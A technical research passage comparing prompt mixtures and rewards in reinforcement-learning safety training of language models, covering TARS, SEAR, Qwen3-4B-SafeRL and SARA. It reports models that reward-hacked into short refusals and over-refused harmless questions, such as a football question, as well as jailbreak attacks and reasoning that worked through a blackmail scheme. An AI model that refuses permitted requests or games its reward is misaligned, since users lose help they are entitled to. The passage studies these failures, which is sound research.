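A ratio-preserving sampler would fix this only if the developer defined harmful and benign-sensitive prompts as separate tasks. If both shared one "safety" label, the sampler could restore safety's 10% share while leaving harmful prompts at 30% of the safety prompts.

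### Whether to restore the share

The case for letting the share shrink is that a policy that refuses 99% of harmful requests has little left to learn from them, while much of the mathematics remains unsolved. In mathematics training, Zhang and Stratos removed unanimous groups and also any problem that the policy got right in more than half its rollouts. They report that this worked significantly better than removing unanimous groups alone. The same rule would drop a harmful prompt once the policy refused it more than half the time, which is far too early for safety. But the result does show that giving nearly solved problems equal attention can be wasteful.

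*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme that moves rollouts between tasks during training. The scheme estimates each task's usefulness by multiplying the task's average absolute advantage by a factor that rises when its rewards have been improving. On mathematics, code and logic puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.517 with this scheme and 0.435 with random sampling. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.600 and 0.556. These comparisons were controlled and averaged over three runs, but they did not cover safety.

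The scheme might sample too few harmful prompts just when the policy is getting worse at refusing them. Near-perfect refusal gives small average advantages, so the scheme would sample harmful prompts less. If refusals then became less reliable, the advantages would grow, but the falling reward would shrink the other factor. That factor would be zero in the extreme case where safety was the only task whose rewards were changing.

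When a task's reward falls, MT-GRPO's reweighting instead gives the task more weight. But it also takes weight away from tasks with high rewards, and a safety set that the model already refuses well would usually have one of the highest. The sampler would then preserve this reduced share. A developer who wants a steady 10% share should use the sampler with fixed weights.

The argument for restoring the harmful prompts' share is that updates from other prompts can weaken refusals, and 15 useful harmful groups may do little to counteract 630 reasoning groups. The size of the problem depends on how much reasoning training weakens safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards maintains a model's safety guardrails, based on tests with a bare prompt and no system message. If this holds generally, mathematics and code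 are less of a threat to refusals. It would not cover the benign-sensitive prompts in a mixed run, because their rewards directly encourage answering.

Harmful prompts that stay in the sampling pool still give some automatic protection, because their effective share would rise from 2.3% to 11% if the refusal rate fell from 99% to 90%. The protection is weaker for rare kinds of request, since failures on one narrow topic may barely change the number of useful groups.

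Restoring the share can let a few odd prompts dominate safety training. In the uneven example above, only 2% of harmful prompts ever gave mixed results, so getting 70 useful groups would take about 3,500 draws. With a pool of 1,000 harmful prompts, each of the 20 mixed ones would appear three or four times in every step. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* gives a similar explanation for its failed run on 30 prompts, in which the few that were still informative would have dominated the updates. The prompts that dominate may be valuable jailbreaks, but they may also be mislabeled borderline requests or requests on which the judge wrongly failed a good refusal.

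Giving the surviving groups more weight would avoid the extra rollouts, but the training signal would still come from only a few prompts. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report on training a model to reason over long documents, draws equal numbers of prompts from five task types, which balances the batch before filtering. It also computes the standard deviation in the advantage over each task instead of each group. Adding this change raised the average score on six benchmarks from 56.86 to 58.62. If the model refused every harmful prompt 99% of the time, the task-wide standard deviation would be about 0.1, and a group with one compliance in 16 would have about six times its usual total squared advantage. That would make up for most of the missing groups, but all of the weight would be on about 15 prompts.

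Even a correct count of useful groups measures influence only roughly. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled tasks equally and compared the size of their gradients. The squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics, and the norm for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics. Tasks with larger gradients did not reliably improve more, and differences in advantages did not explain the differences in gradient size. If a useful safety group had four times the influence of a reasoning group, an effective share of 2.3% would act like about 8.6%. With a quarter of the influence, it would act like about 0.6%.

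The way to correct a low share should also depend on its cause. *CHASE* describes safety-trained models that mostly refuse plain harmful requests and mostly comply with adversarial rewrites, so GRPO has few contrasting responses to compare for either kind of prompt. Finding the rare refusals by oversampling the rewrites takes a lot of compute. *CHASE* instead collects the occasional refusals that the GRPO-trained policy produces and uses them for supervised training. A language model supplies refusals for prompts where the policy produces none.

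Restoring the full 10% share with prompts that the policy already refuses looks hard to justify at a 99% refusal rate and wasteful at 99.9%. Harder prompts would be a better way to raise the share. If the developer replaced the 100 harmful prompts with jailbreaks that the policy refuses 90% of the time, 86 jailbreaks would be enough to reach 10%, with no extra rollouts. The original prompts could stay in the run at a low fixed rate to catch any drop in refusals.

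## TARS: five proportions of harmful prompts compared

Besides knowing how filtering distorts a mixture, a developer needs to know which mixture to aim for. Kim and colleagues addressed this directly by comparing five values of λ for TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety).

It is a controlled comparison, but the mixture contains no mathematics or programming tasks. A λ of 0.5 is therefore only a harmful fraction and gives no guidance on how much of a reasoning batch should go to safety. (The later SAVeR² recipe, whose developers re-ran TARS for comparison, does include reasoning prompts.)

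### From one base model to five mixtures

The base model was Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Kim and colleagues first gave it a light supervised warm-up. They took 1,000 harmful prompts (400 from WildJailbreak, 300 from Aegis2.0 and 300 from SafeEdit, another collection of harmful requests), collected four DeepSeek-R1 responses to each, and removed those with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600 examples. The responses didn't all have to be safe, since they only had to show the model what reasoning about a request looks like.

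The warm-up ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Kim and colleagues also tried a heavier warm-up of six epochs at $1 \times 10^{-4}$. Reinforcement learning from that starting point gave a narrower and worse range of trade-offs between safety and refusal, which they attribute to less varied responses. That explanation fits GRPO, which has little to compare when its eight rollouts are nearly identical.

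TARS used 2,000 harmful prompts for reinforcement learning: 800 from WildJailbreak, 400 from Aegis2.0, and 800 generated by attacking the warmed-up model with rainbow teaming. This method searches for prompts that the model handles badly and stores them in a grid of 10 risks and 12 styles, such as slang or role play. So 40% of the harmful prompts targeted the model's own weaknesses, which should have reduced the number of unanimous groups early in training.

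Half of the harmless prompts were everyday instructions from UltraFeedback, such as a question about souvenirs from local markets. The other half were benign-sensitive prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench, such as a request for a tutorial on running a clearly fictional parody account.

| λ | Harmful | Everyday | Benign-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
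| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 100 | 100 |

Because the total is fixed, raising λ also removes harmless prompts. Between the first row and the last, the number of harmful prompts grows ninefold while the number of benign-sensitive ones falls to a ninth. The comparison can't show which of these changes altered the model's behaviour. That matters to a developer who could add harmful prompts without giving up any harmless ones.

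Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt for three epochs, or 48,000 rollouts in all. Each run took 5 to 10 hours on four A6000 GPUs.

### Two rewards and a format check

Harmful and harmless prompts had separate rewards. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's Moderation API scored the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment and violence, with higher scores meaning more harmful content. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores, the safety reward is

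$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max(s_i) < 0.1 \\ 1 - \max(s_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues added the 0.1 threshold to give the policy more freedom to explore. The API scored only the final answer, so the reasoning could contain anything.

For harmless prompts, including the benign-sensitive ones, the reward came from a preference model called GRM, with a sigmoid function converting its unbounded output to a number between 0 and 1. In both cases, the reward was set to 0 if the response lacked properly marked reasoning.

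### What changed as λ rose

Kim and colleagues measured safety on 400 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench test set under four automated attacks. GCG and AutoDAN use access to the model's internals, while PAIR and PAP reword the request. They measured over-refusal by counting how often the model answered the harmless prompts in XSTest.

As λ, the fraction of harmful prompts, increased, safety and refusals both rose and reasoning became shorter. The model trained at λ = 0.1 answered harmless prompts most often, and the model trained at 0.9 answered them least often.

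Kim and colleagues plot the five results on a graph without listing the values, but they give more detail for λ = 0.5. Under the PAIR attack, nearly all of that model's responses kept the reasoning format, and the model resisted the attack in 94.45% of those. The GCG attack broke the format in about 31% of responses. The model resisted GCG in 92.79% of the responses that kept the format and 83.82% of those that didn't, which works out to about 90% overall.

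The same model averaged 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it wasn't qualified to give. It seems to have reasoned longer when the right answer was less obvious.

The best λ depends on how many needless refusals a developer will accept, because each value strikes a different balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. The range may also differ for a larger model, or for one with more reasoning skill to lose.

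Kim and colleagues checked whether the λ = 0.5 model had lost ability in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It scored somewhat above the base model on MATH-500 and GPQA and slightly below it on MMLU-Pro. This is mildly reassuring, but all the models scored low compared with dedicated reasoning models, so the results are little evidence of what would happen to a policy that starts out strong at mathematics.

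### Training on harmful prompts alone

Kim and colleagues first trained with only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its ceiling and the responses became much shorter. The resulting model also refused harmless questions. Asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might lead to injuries and offered remarks about fair play instead. When the warm-up data contained examples with empty reasoning, the policy learned to skip reasoning and give one-line refusals.

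The TARS paper describes this as reward hacking, in which the policy settles on the shortest kind of reasoning it saw during the warm-up. The way GRPO assigns advantages probably explains this, though this is an inference. Early in training, some long responses end in unsafe answers, while short refusals almost never do, so the short refusals tend to get positive advantages. Once every rollout is a refusal, the rewards are equal and only the KL penalty pulls the reasoning back towards its earlier length.

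One remedy was to add harmless prompts, and the other was to keep only harmful prompts and score them with GRM, which considers the quality of the whole answer. (Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was later trained on harmful prompts alone with a hybrid reward.) Both remedies gave similar trade-offs between safety and helpfulness, as did combining GRM scoring with an even mixture of prompts. Mixing offered a wider range of trade-offs, because a developer could raise λ to get more safety and less helpfulness. The main argument for separate rewards is therefore that they give developers more control.

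Including benign-sensitive prompts among the harmless ones lowered refusals at λ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 while leaving safety about the same. This improved the trade-off between safety and refusals, whereas changing λ only moves a model along the existing trade-off curve.

It also took only 100 benign-sensitive prompts at λ = 0.9, or 5% of the 2,000. A developer whose model refuses too much should probably try adding such prompts before lowering λ, since lowering λ also reduces safety. However, XSTest contains the same general kind of prompt, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of harmless requests.

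### Why supervised training barely responded

Kim and colleagues trained models on the same five mixtures with three other methods. Models trained with reinforcement learning but no written reasoning also became safer and less compliant as λ rose, so the response to λ doesn't depend on reasoning. Changing λ had little effect on the safety of models trained with supervised fine-tuning or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given responses.

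Their explanation is that supervised training overfits to prompts like those in its data, whereas reinforcement learning lets the policy explore and adapt. There may be a further reason, which follows from the loss. In simplified form, supervised training minimises

$$L(\lambda) = \lambda\,L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{harmless}}$$

where each part measures how poorly the model reproduces the given responses. A model that can minimise both parts at once also minimises the total for every λ between 0 and 1. The proportions then affect how fast it learns each part, but not where it ends up.

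The supervised runs may have come close to this. With eight responses per prompt, batches of 16 and three epochs, they made about 3,000 updates at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate 300 times lower and, if its batches of 32 counted prompts, made about 190 updates. In principle, the best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on λ in reinforcement learning either. But a short run at a low learning rate would stop long before the policy had learned to treat every prompt separately, so the balance of the mixture would still affect the results. The comparison between the two methods may therefore partly reflect their different learning rates and numbers of updates.

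The quality of the responses could matter too. The supervised runs trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which Zhang, Loye and colleagues found to be poor training data for safety. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on R1 responses that had passed a safety filter lowered the average success rate of attacks only from 63.3% to 38.0%. When they prompted R1 to refuse firmly and consistently in the training responses, the rate fell to 6.7%.

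They trace much of the difference to "weak vacillation", where the model rejects the harmful request in its reasoning but hesitates over how the request is framed, such as a persona the user wants it to adopt. The filter raised the share of responses with this flaw from 33% to 66%, because it removed most other flaws but not this one. If the harmful examples teach hesitation, adding more of them will not make a model much safer.

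Kim and colleagues tried using the TARS rewards to select the best eight of 16 R1 responses, and it didn't help. But those rewards score only the answer, so they would not have penalized hesitation in the reasoning.

### Supervised tests at the extremes

The mixture does affect supervised training when it leaves out one kind of prompt entirely. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, with and without 100 benign examples. The table gives the ranges across three styles of safety reasoning.

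| Training set | Harmful fraction | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful | 100% | 1.3–2.0% | Up to 54.7% |
| 1,000 harmful, 100 benign | 91% | 4.0–7.3% | 6.7–12.0% |

The benign examples removed most of the over-refusal, but the attack success rate roughly tripled from a low starting rate. The reduction in over-refusal may be smaller on other tests, because the benign training examples and the over-refusal test both came from XSTest, although the questions were different.

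In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite extreme, starting from no safety data. They teach a model to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with the phrase "Let's think about safety first". For these prompts, they train only on the phrase's eight tokens and let the model continue freely. The rest of the training set consists of mathematics problems with full solutions, so the ratio they varied is the share of safety data in the training set, unlike λ.

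In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a safety share of 10%, or just eight examples, substantially reduced harmful responses. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell by about 1%. Both measures stayed roughly flat as the safety share rose from 10% to 100%.

The *SAFEPATH* result doesn't establish 10% as the right proportion for reinforcement learning. Every harmful prompt in *SAFEPATH* has the same short target, so a few examples may be enough to teach it. Learning when to refuse and when to answer is harder. The ratio test also measured ability with science questions rather than mathematics, and it didn't measure over-refusal.

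Under the same training settings, the wording of the phrase had a large effect. With "Let's think about safety first", the model scored 84.0 on MATH-500, down from 90.4 before training. With "I think it's a harmful request", it scored 47.6, because it sometimes attached the phrase to mathematics problems and then stopped working on them. It also gave fewer harmful responses on the BeaverTails test, 2.7% instead of 7.7%, but few developers would accept such a large drop in mathematics performance for that improvement.

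Together, these supervised results suggest that the first few examples of a missing kind matter a great deal and that the exact proportion matters much less after that. The TARS comparison didn't test the extremes. Even at λ = 0.1, its supervised run had 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, on top of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the warm-up. At λ = 0.9, it still had 200 harmless prompts.

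The number of examples can matter separately from their proportion. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often with 1,000 safety examples than with 100, though over-refusal was slightly higher.

### Safe answers stop giving a signal

The TARS reward may explain why reinforcement learning kept responding across the whole range of λ. The explanation below is inferred from the reward's definition, and Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

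If all eight answers to a harmful prompt have the right format and a top moderation score below 0.1, each earns a reward of exactly 1, so every advantage is zero. This is true whether the scores are 0.001 or 0.09, and whether an answer is a thoughtful refusal or an irrelevant remark.

Harmless prompts, by contrast, keep contributing to the update no matter how well the policy already answers them, because GRM's graded scores will almost never tie.

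The threshold also creates a jump in the reward. An answer that scores 0.099 earns 1, while one that scores 0.101 earns 0.899. If one of eight answers exceeds the threshold, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, no matter how far it exceeds the threshold.

Let $q$ be the chance that an answer to a harmful prompt scores 0.1 or more. The prompt gives a useful group if at least one of the eight answers does so, which has probability

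$$u = 1 - (1-q)^8$$

This differs from the pass-or-fail formula, because harmful answers get graded scores and so give a signal even when all eight are harmful. If every harmless group is useful, the effective harmful fraction is

$$\frac{\lambda u}{\lambda u + (1 - \lambda)}$$

| λ | $q$ = 20% | $q$ = 5% | $q$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 25% | 7% |
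| 0.7 | 66% | 44% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 75% | 41% |

As long as the policy often gives harmful answers, the effective fraction of harmful prompts is close to the planned one. Once 99% of its answers are safe, most of the useful groups come from harmless prompts, even at λ = 0.9, and training on them mostly rewards helpful answers.

This may let the two kinds of prompt balance each other. Training on harmless prompts makes the policy more likely to answer. If it then answers some harmful prompts unsafely, those prompts start giving a training signal again and counteract the change. With more harmful prompts in the mixture, it takes fewer unsafe answers to produce the same effect.

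As an invented example, suppose one useful harmful group cancels the pull of five harmless groups. The two sides then balance when $5\lambda u = 1 - \lambda$. At λ = 0.5, this happens when 2.8% of answers to harmful prompts are unsafe, and at λ = 0.9, when 0.3% are. At λ = 0.1, there are too few harmful prompts to balance the pull of the harmless ones. Real training is more complicated, and 190 updates may not be enough to reach a balance, but the sketch reproduces the pattern in TARS, where a higher λ gives a safer and more reluctant model.

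It also suggests that the best λ depends on the safety reward. If a developer replaced the threshold with a graded score, more groups of responses to harmful prompts would contribute to training, and the same λ would probably put more weight on safety. Some of that extra weight would go to meaningless differences between equally good refusals.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

Kim and Kumar (2026), from the same research group, later argued in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that the TARS approach leaves the underlying trade-off in place. They accept that reasoning before answering reduces over-refusal, but say the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have made anyway.

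To test this, they gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The models rarely explored harmful ideas in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. The models seldom considered a dangerous reading of a request and then recovered. Because all the prompts were harmful, the test shows only indirectly why models refuse harmless ones.

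SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) rewards the model for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the reasoning is its highest moderation score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer is 1 minus its highest moderation score. The idea is that a model can better tell whether the user means the harmful reading of a request if it has thought that reading through. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a preference model's score and GPT-5-mini's judgement of whether the response is a refusal.

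Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The safety of the answers soon levelled off, while the reasoning kept growing more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. We would expect safety to level off early if safe refusals are easy to learn, so this result from a closely related set-up gives some support to the inference about TARS.

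They then excluded rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score. That overcorrected, and the reasoning became less harmful over time. In the starting model, harmful reasoning usually led to harmful answers, so training for safe answers was enough to discourage harmful reasoning.

The version that worked gives each part of the response its own advantage. Suppose one rollout scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer, while another scores 0 and 1. Both total 1, so a summed reward doesn't distinguish them. With separate advantages, the update reinforces the first rollout's reasoning and the second rollout's answer.

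The prompt mixture was a fixed 1:1 split between harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, Aegis2.0 and SafeEdit. The harmless ones came mainly from UltraFeedback. OR-Bench supplied 10% of the harmless prompts, so benign-sensitive prompts made up about 5% of the whole set, compared with 25% in TARS at λ = 0.5. This is one developer's setting and doesn't show that 5% is better than 25%.

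Kim and Kumar measured safety under PAIR and GCG attacks, and compliance on harmless prompts from XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, a test set covering national security and public safety. They combined the safety and compliance rates into one score using the quadratic mean, which is the square root of the average of the squares.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
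| Same data, both rewards summed | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Same data, answer reward only (TARS reproduction) | 0.892 |

The three smaller models shared their starting point, data and reward models, so the prompt mixture can't explain the differences between them. Each was an average of the weights from four training runs, because Kim and Kumar found quality could vary between runs and checkpoints. If TARS varied similarly, small differences between neighbouring values of λ would be hard to trust.

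The combined score is a weak measure of the balance between safety and compliance. A model that refused everything would get about 0.71, and one with 98% safety and 80% compliance would score slightly higher than one with 89% on both. SEAR's lead of 0.038 over the TARS reproduction is therefore not enough to conclude that it makes fewer needless refusals.

A second test inserted several sentences of harmful reasoning at the start of each model's reasoning. On harmful prompts from ClearHarm, SEAR's answers averaged 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the TARS reproduction and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B. On Fortress, the figures were 0.815, 0.769 and 0.677, in the same order. The Moderation API both supplied the training reward and graded these answers, so an independent judge might find a smaller gap.

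SEAR can also lead the model to write harmful content in its reasoning, which these scores don't measure because they cover only the final answer. In one published example, the model works through how to carry out a blackmail scheme before declining to help. A developer would have to filter such reasoning before showing it to users, or hide it.

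## Qwen3-4B-SafeRL: training on harmful prompts only

Kim and colleagues avoided blanket refusal either by adding harmless prompts or by scoring harmful ones with a reward that also counts helpfulness. Alibaba's Qwen team used the second method, with far more prompts, to train the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes training with no harmless prompts, mathematics or code, so the safety share and the harmful fraction were both 100%.

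The reward came from the guard model Qwen3Guard, a classifier that screens prompts and responses. It labels responses as safe, controversial or unsafe, and detects refusals. "Controversial" covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or the developer's safety policy.

### Which prompts survived

Qwen started with the plain harmful requests and the harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak's training set. The original Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt in thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, and eight in non-thinking mode. For each mode, Qwen kept only the prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, because a group of all-safe or all-unsafe responses gives no gradient. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

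The two categories contain 132,778 prompts. If Qwen sampled them all, the filter kept about 10% in thinking mode and 5% in non-thinking mode, or one prompt for roughly every 78 and 159 responses, respectively. The small share of prompts with mixed responses suggests that a prompt's wording largely determined how the model behaved. If every prompt had the same 59% chance of a safe response, fewer than 2% of prompts would have had all safe or all unsafe responses.

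Qwen doesn't report how many of the discarded prompts always drew safe responses and how many always drew unsafe ones, but a rough estimate is possible. On the test set, one judge rated 41% of the original model's thinking-mode responses unsafe. At that rate, sampling one response to each of the 82,728 training jailbreaks would produce about 34,000 unsafe responses. The 13,700 mixed prompts could account for at most about 12,000 of these, so the filter probably discarded more than 20,000 jailbreaks that always drew unsafe responses.

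Those were the model's worst failures, and Qwen filtered only once, before training. Yet the same judge rated only 2.6% of the trained model's responses unsafe. If the estimate is roughly right, training on the mixed prompts also fixed many failures on the kind of prompts the filter removed. This should somewhat reassure developers who discard such prompts, although a stricter judge found more failures remaining.

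### What each reward does to a refusal

Qwen trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes advantages as GRPO does but limits changes in the probability of whole responses instead of individual tokens. Qwen compared two rewards on harmful prompts.

The guard-only reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A controversial label earns 0. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, $W$, from a preference model called WorldPM:

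$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, W) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, W) & \text{if the response is a refusal} \\ W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As long as $W$ is above −5, an unsafe response earns −10 and a refusal earns −5. A response that engages with the request without harmful content ("safe help") earns $W$. The table gives the advantages in four hypothetical groups of eight responses, with $W = 2$.

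| Group | Refusal, guard-only | Refusal, hybrid | Safe help, guard-only | Safe help, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 unsafe, 4 refusals | +1 | +1 | – | – |
| 4 unsafe, 3 refusals, 1 safe help | +1 | +0.41 | +1 | +2.16 |
| 7 refusals, 1 safe help | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 8 refusals | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Both rewards reinforce refusal when the only alternative is a harmful answer. When there is also a safe, helpful answer, the hybrid reward scores it above refusal, while the guard-only reward scores the two equally.

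A policy that always refuses gets no gradient from either reward, because every response in the group gets the same score. The guard-only reward gives every refusal full marks, and the hybrid reward gives every refusal the same penalty. The penalty works only while the policy still produces some safe, helpful responses, so it might have little effect on a model that starts out refusing almost everything.

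Qwen's filter also suits the guard-only reward better than the hybrid one. If a prompt gets seven refusals and one safe, helpful response, the filter discards it because all eight responses are safe. Under the hybrid reward, that prompt would have trained the policy directly against refusing. Filtering on the reward instead of the safety label would have kept it.

The guard-only reward has no explicit term for refusal, but it probably favours refusal indirectly. The guard will almost certainly label a refusal "safe", while an attempt at safe help sometimes strays into controversial or unsafe content. If such attempts succeed 80% of the time, their average reward is 0.8, compared with about 1 for refusals.

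The hybrid reward reverses this preference, at some cost to safety. Suppose an attempt to help earns 2 with probability $q$ and −10 otherwise. Its average reward exceeds the refusal's −5 when

$$2q - 10(1-q) > -5, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.42$$

With these numbers, the policy would do better on average by attempting an answer than by refusing, even if more than half of its attempts were unsafe. If the refusal penalty were −1 instead of −5, more than 75% of attempts would have to be safe for attempting to be better. The sizes of the two penalties therefore help determine how readily the policy refuses, as the harmful fraction does in TARS.

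### The results

Qwen tested the models on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. It used two judges other than Qwen3Guard, the large language model Qwen3-235B and the classifier WildGuard, so that the models would not score well by exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes. It also used WildGuard to measure refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and model | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
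|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking: original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking: hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking: original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
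| Thinking: hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The model trained with the guard-only reward became nearly perfectly safe by refusing almost everything in the test, much like the collapse that Kim and colleagues saw. The hybrid reward also made the model much safer, but kept refusals near or below their original level. Since both runs used the same harmful prompts, this is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the difference in refusals.

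The hybrid model's measured safety gain depends on the judge. WildGuard rated 2.6% of the model's thinking-mode responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 16.6% unsafe. The judges barely disagreed about the guard-only model, because its flat refusals are easy to judge.

In one published example, a user asked how someone could make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look like an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original model described a rigged step and a cover-up. Instead of refusing, the hybrid model gave advice on motive, ambiguous evidence and consequences, but no method.

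*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared the released SafeRL model with the original Qwen3-4B and found that the gains in robustness to attacks differed widely between categories of harm. Under the GCG attack, SafeRL was easier to break than the original.

The training had mixed effects on reasoning, although neither run included reasoning tasks. With the hybrid reward, the thinking-mode score fell by 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 2.1 points on AIME. Qwen says the model retained its general capabilities, which seems fair for programming but overstated for GPQA. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell how much of the fall is due to chance.

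### What the refusal rate leaves out

Over-refusal concerns only the 210 benign prompts, but Qwen doesn't specify which prompts the refusal rate covers. It probably covers more than the benign ones, because with one response to each of those 210 prompts, 11 refusals would give 5.2% and 12 would give 5.7%, but no number would give the reported 5.3%. The original model's 6.5% is impossible for the same reason.

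If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model in thinking mode refused all but about 106 of them, so it must have refused at least 104 of the 210 benign prompts, or about half. The hybrid model's rate of 6.2% would mean about 137 refusals, which could include anywhere from none to 65% of the benign prompts.

Even a separate figure for the benign prompts would be imprecise. At a true refusal rate of 5%, chance alone would move the measured rate by about 3 points in either direction. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also works with Qwen3-4B but tests over-refusal more broadly, using XSTest, OKTest, the hard part of OR-Bench, and the benign parts of WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

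The other benchmarks can't show whether the model wrongly refuses benign-sensitive prompts. The guard-only model refused about 95% of the safety test, yet it lost only 2 points on Arena-Hard in thinking mode and did slightly better on AIME. It evidently kept answering ordinary requests, so its refusals must have been concentrated on prompts that resembled its training data. Benign-sensitive prompts are the harmless prompts most likely to be refused as a result.

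### Whether the reward can replace harmless prompts

The hybrid reward prevented the collapse into refusal, so harmless prompts aren't necessary to prevent it. Kim and colleagues' smaller experiment supports this conclusion. *CHASE* offers weaker support. It describes benign examples as unnecessary during GRPO and critical during supervised training, but its GRPO policy refused adversarial prompts only sporadically, so there was little refusal for benign examples to counteract.

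A guard-only reward doesn't always lead to collapse either. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training on guard feedback alone made responses to benign prompts more helpful for every model except the smallest. This doesn't contradict Qwen's result, because the reward serves a different purpose there. It steers responses away from cases where a safety filter is unsure.

Besides preventing collapse, harmless prompts can discourage the policy from redirecting questions it should answer. On a harmful prompt, the hybrid reward favours a safe alternative to what the user asked for, but a benign-sensitive prompt should get the actual answer. A policy trained only on harmful prompts could learn to redirect anything that looks suspicious, for example by answering a novelist's innocent question about poisons with general advice on building suspense. A refusal classifier might count that as a normal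 answer, but a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts would penalise it, because a rollout that answered the question would score higher.

A test of this would add benign-sensitive prompts to the same harmful ones, train once with each of the two rewards, and report helpfulness on benign-sensitive prompts separately. If the added prompts helped little under the hybrid reward, a developer could reasonably leave them out. Qwen's two runs can't show whether the added prompts would help or how many would be enough.

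Adding harmless prompts wouldn't guarantee a good result. Kim and Kumar included them in the first version of SEAR, and over-refusal still got worse. They attribute this partly to harmful and harmless prompts sharing one KL budget.

### SARA: different rewards for harmful and benign prompts

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) took the mixed approach. Its method, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), trains on 1,000 harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset and 1,000 benign-sensitive prompts from FalseReject, so half the prompts are harmful. It uses four rollouts per prompt and one pass through the data.

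On benign prompts, a language model scores how much the answer refuses, from 0 to 10, and a lower score earns a higher reward. On harmful prompts, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{reasoning}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{answer}}$$

The two $R$ terms on the right are safety scores between 0 and 1 from a guard model. $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number before the first sentence in which the model recognises the harm and turns away from helping. If there is no such sentence, $k = N$ and the reasoning gets no reward.

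Under this reward, a policy that always refuses a harmful prompt can still get a gradient. If all the safety scores are 1, a rollout in which the model recognises the harm in its first sentence gets a reward of 1, while one in which it takes half its reasoning to do so gets 0.75. The update then favours earlier recognition, whereas both of Qwen's rewards would usually give these rollouts zero advantages.

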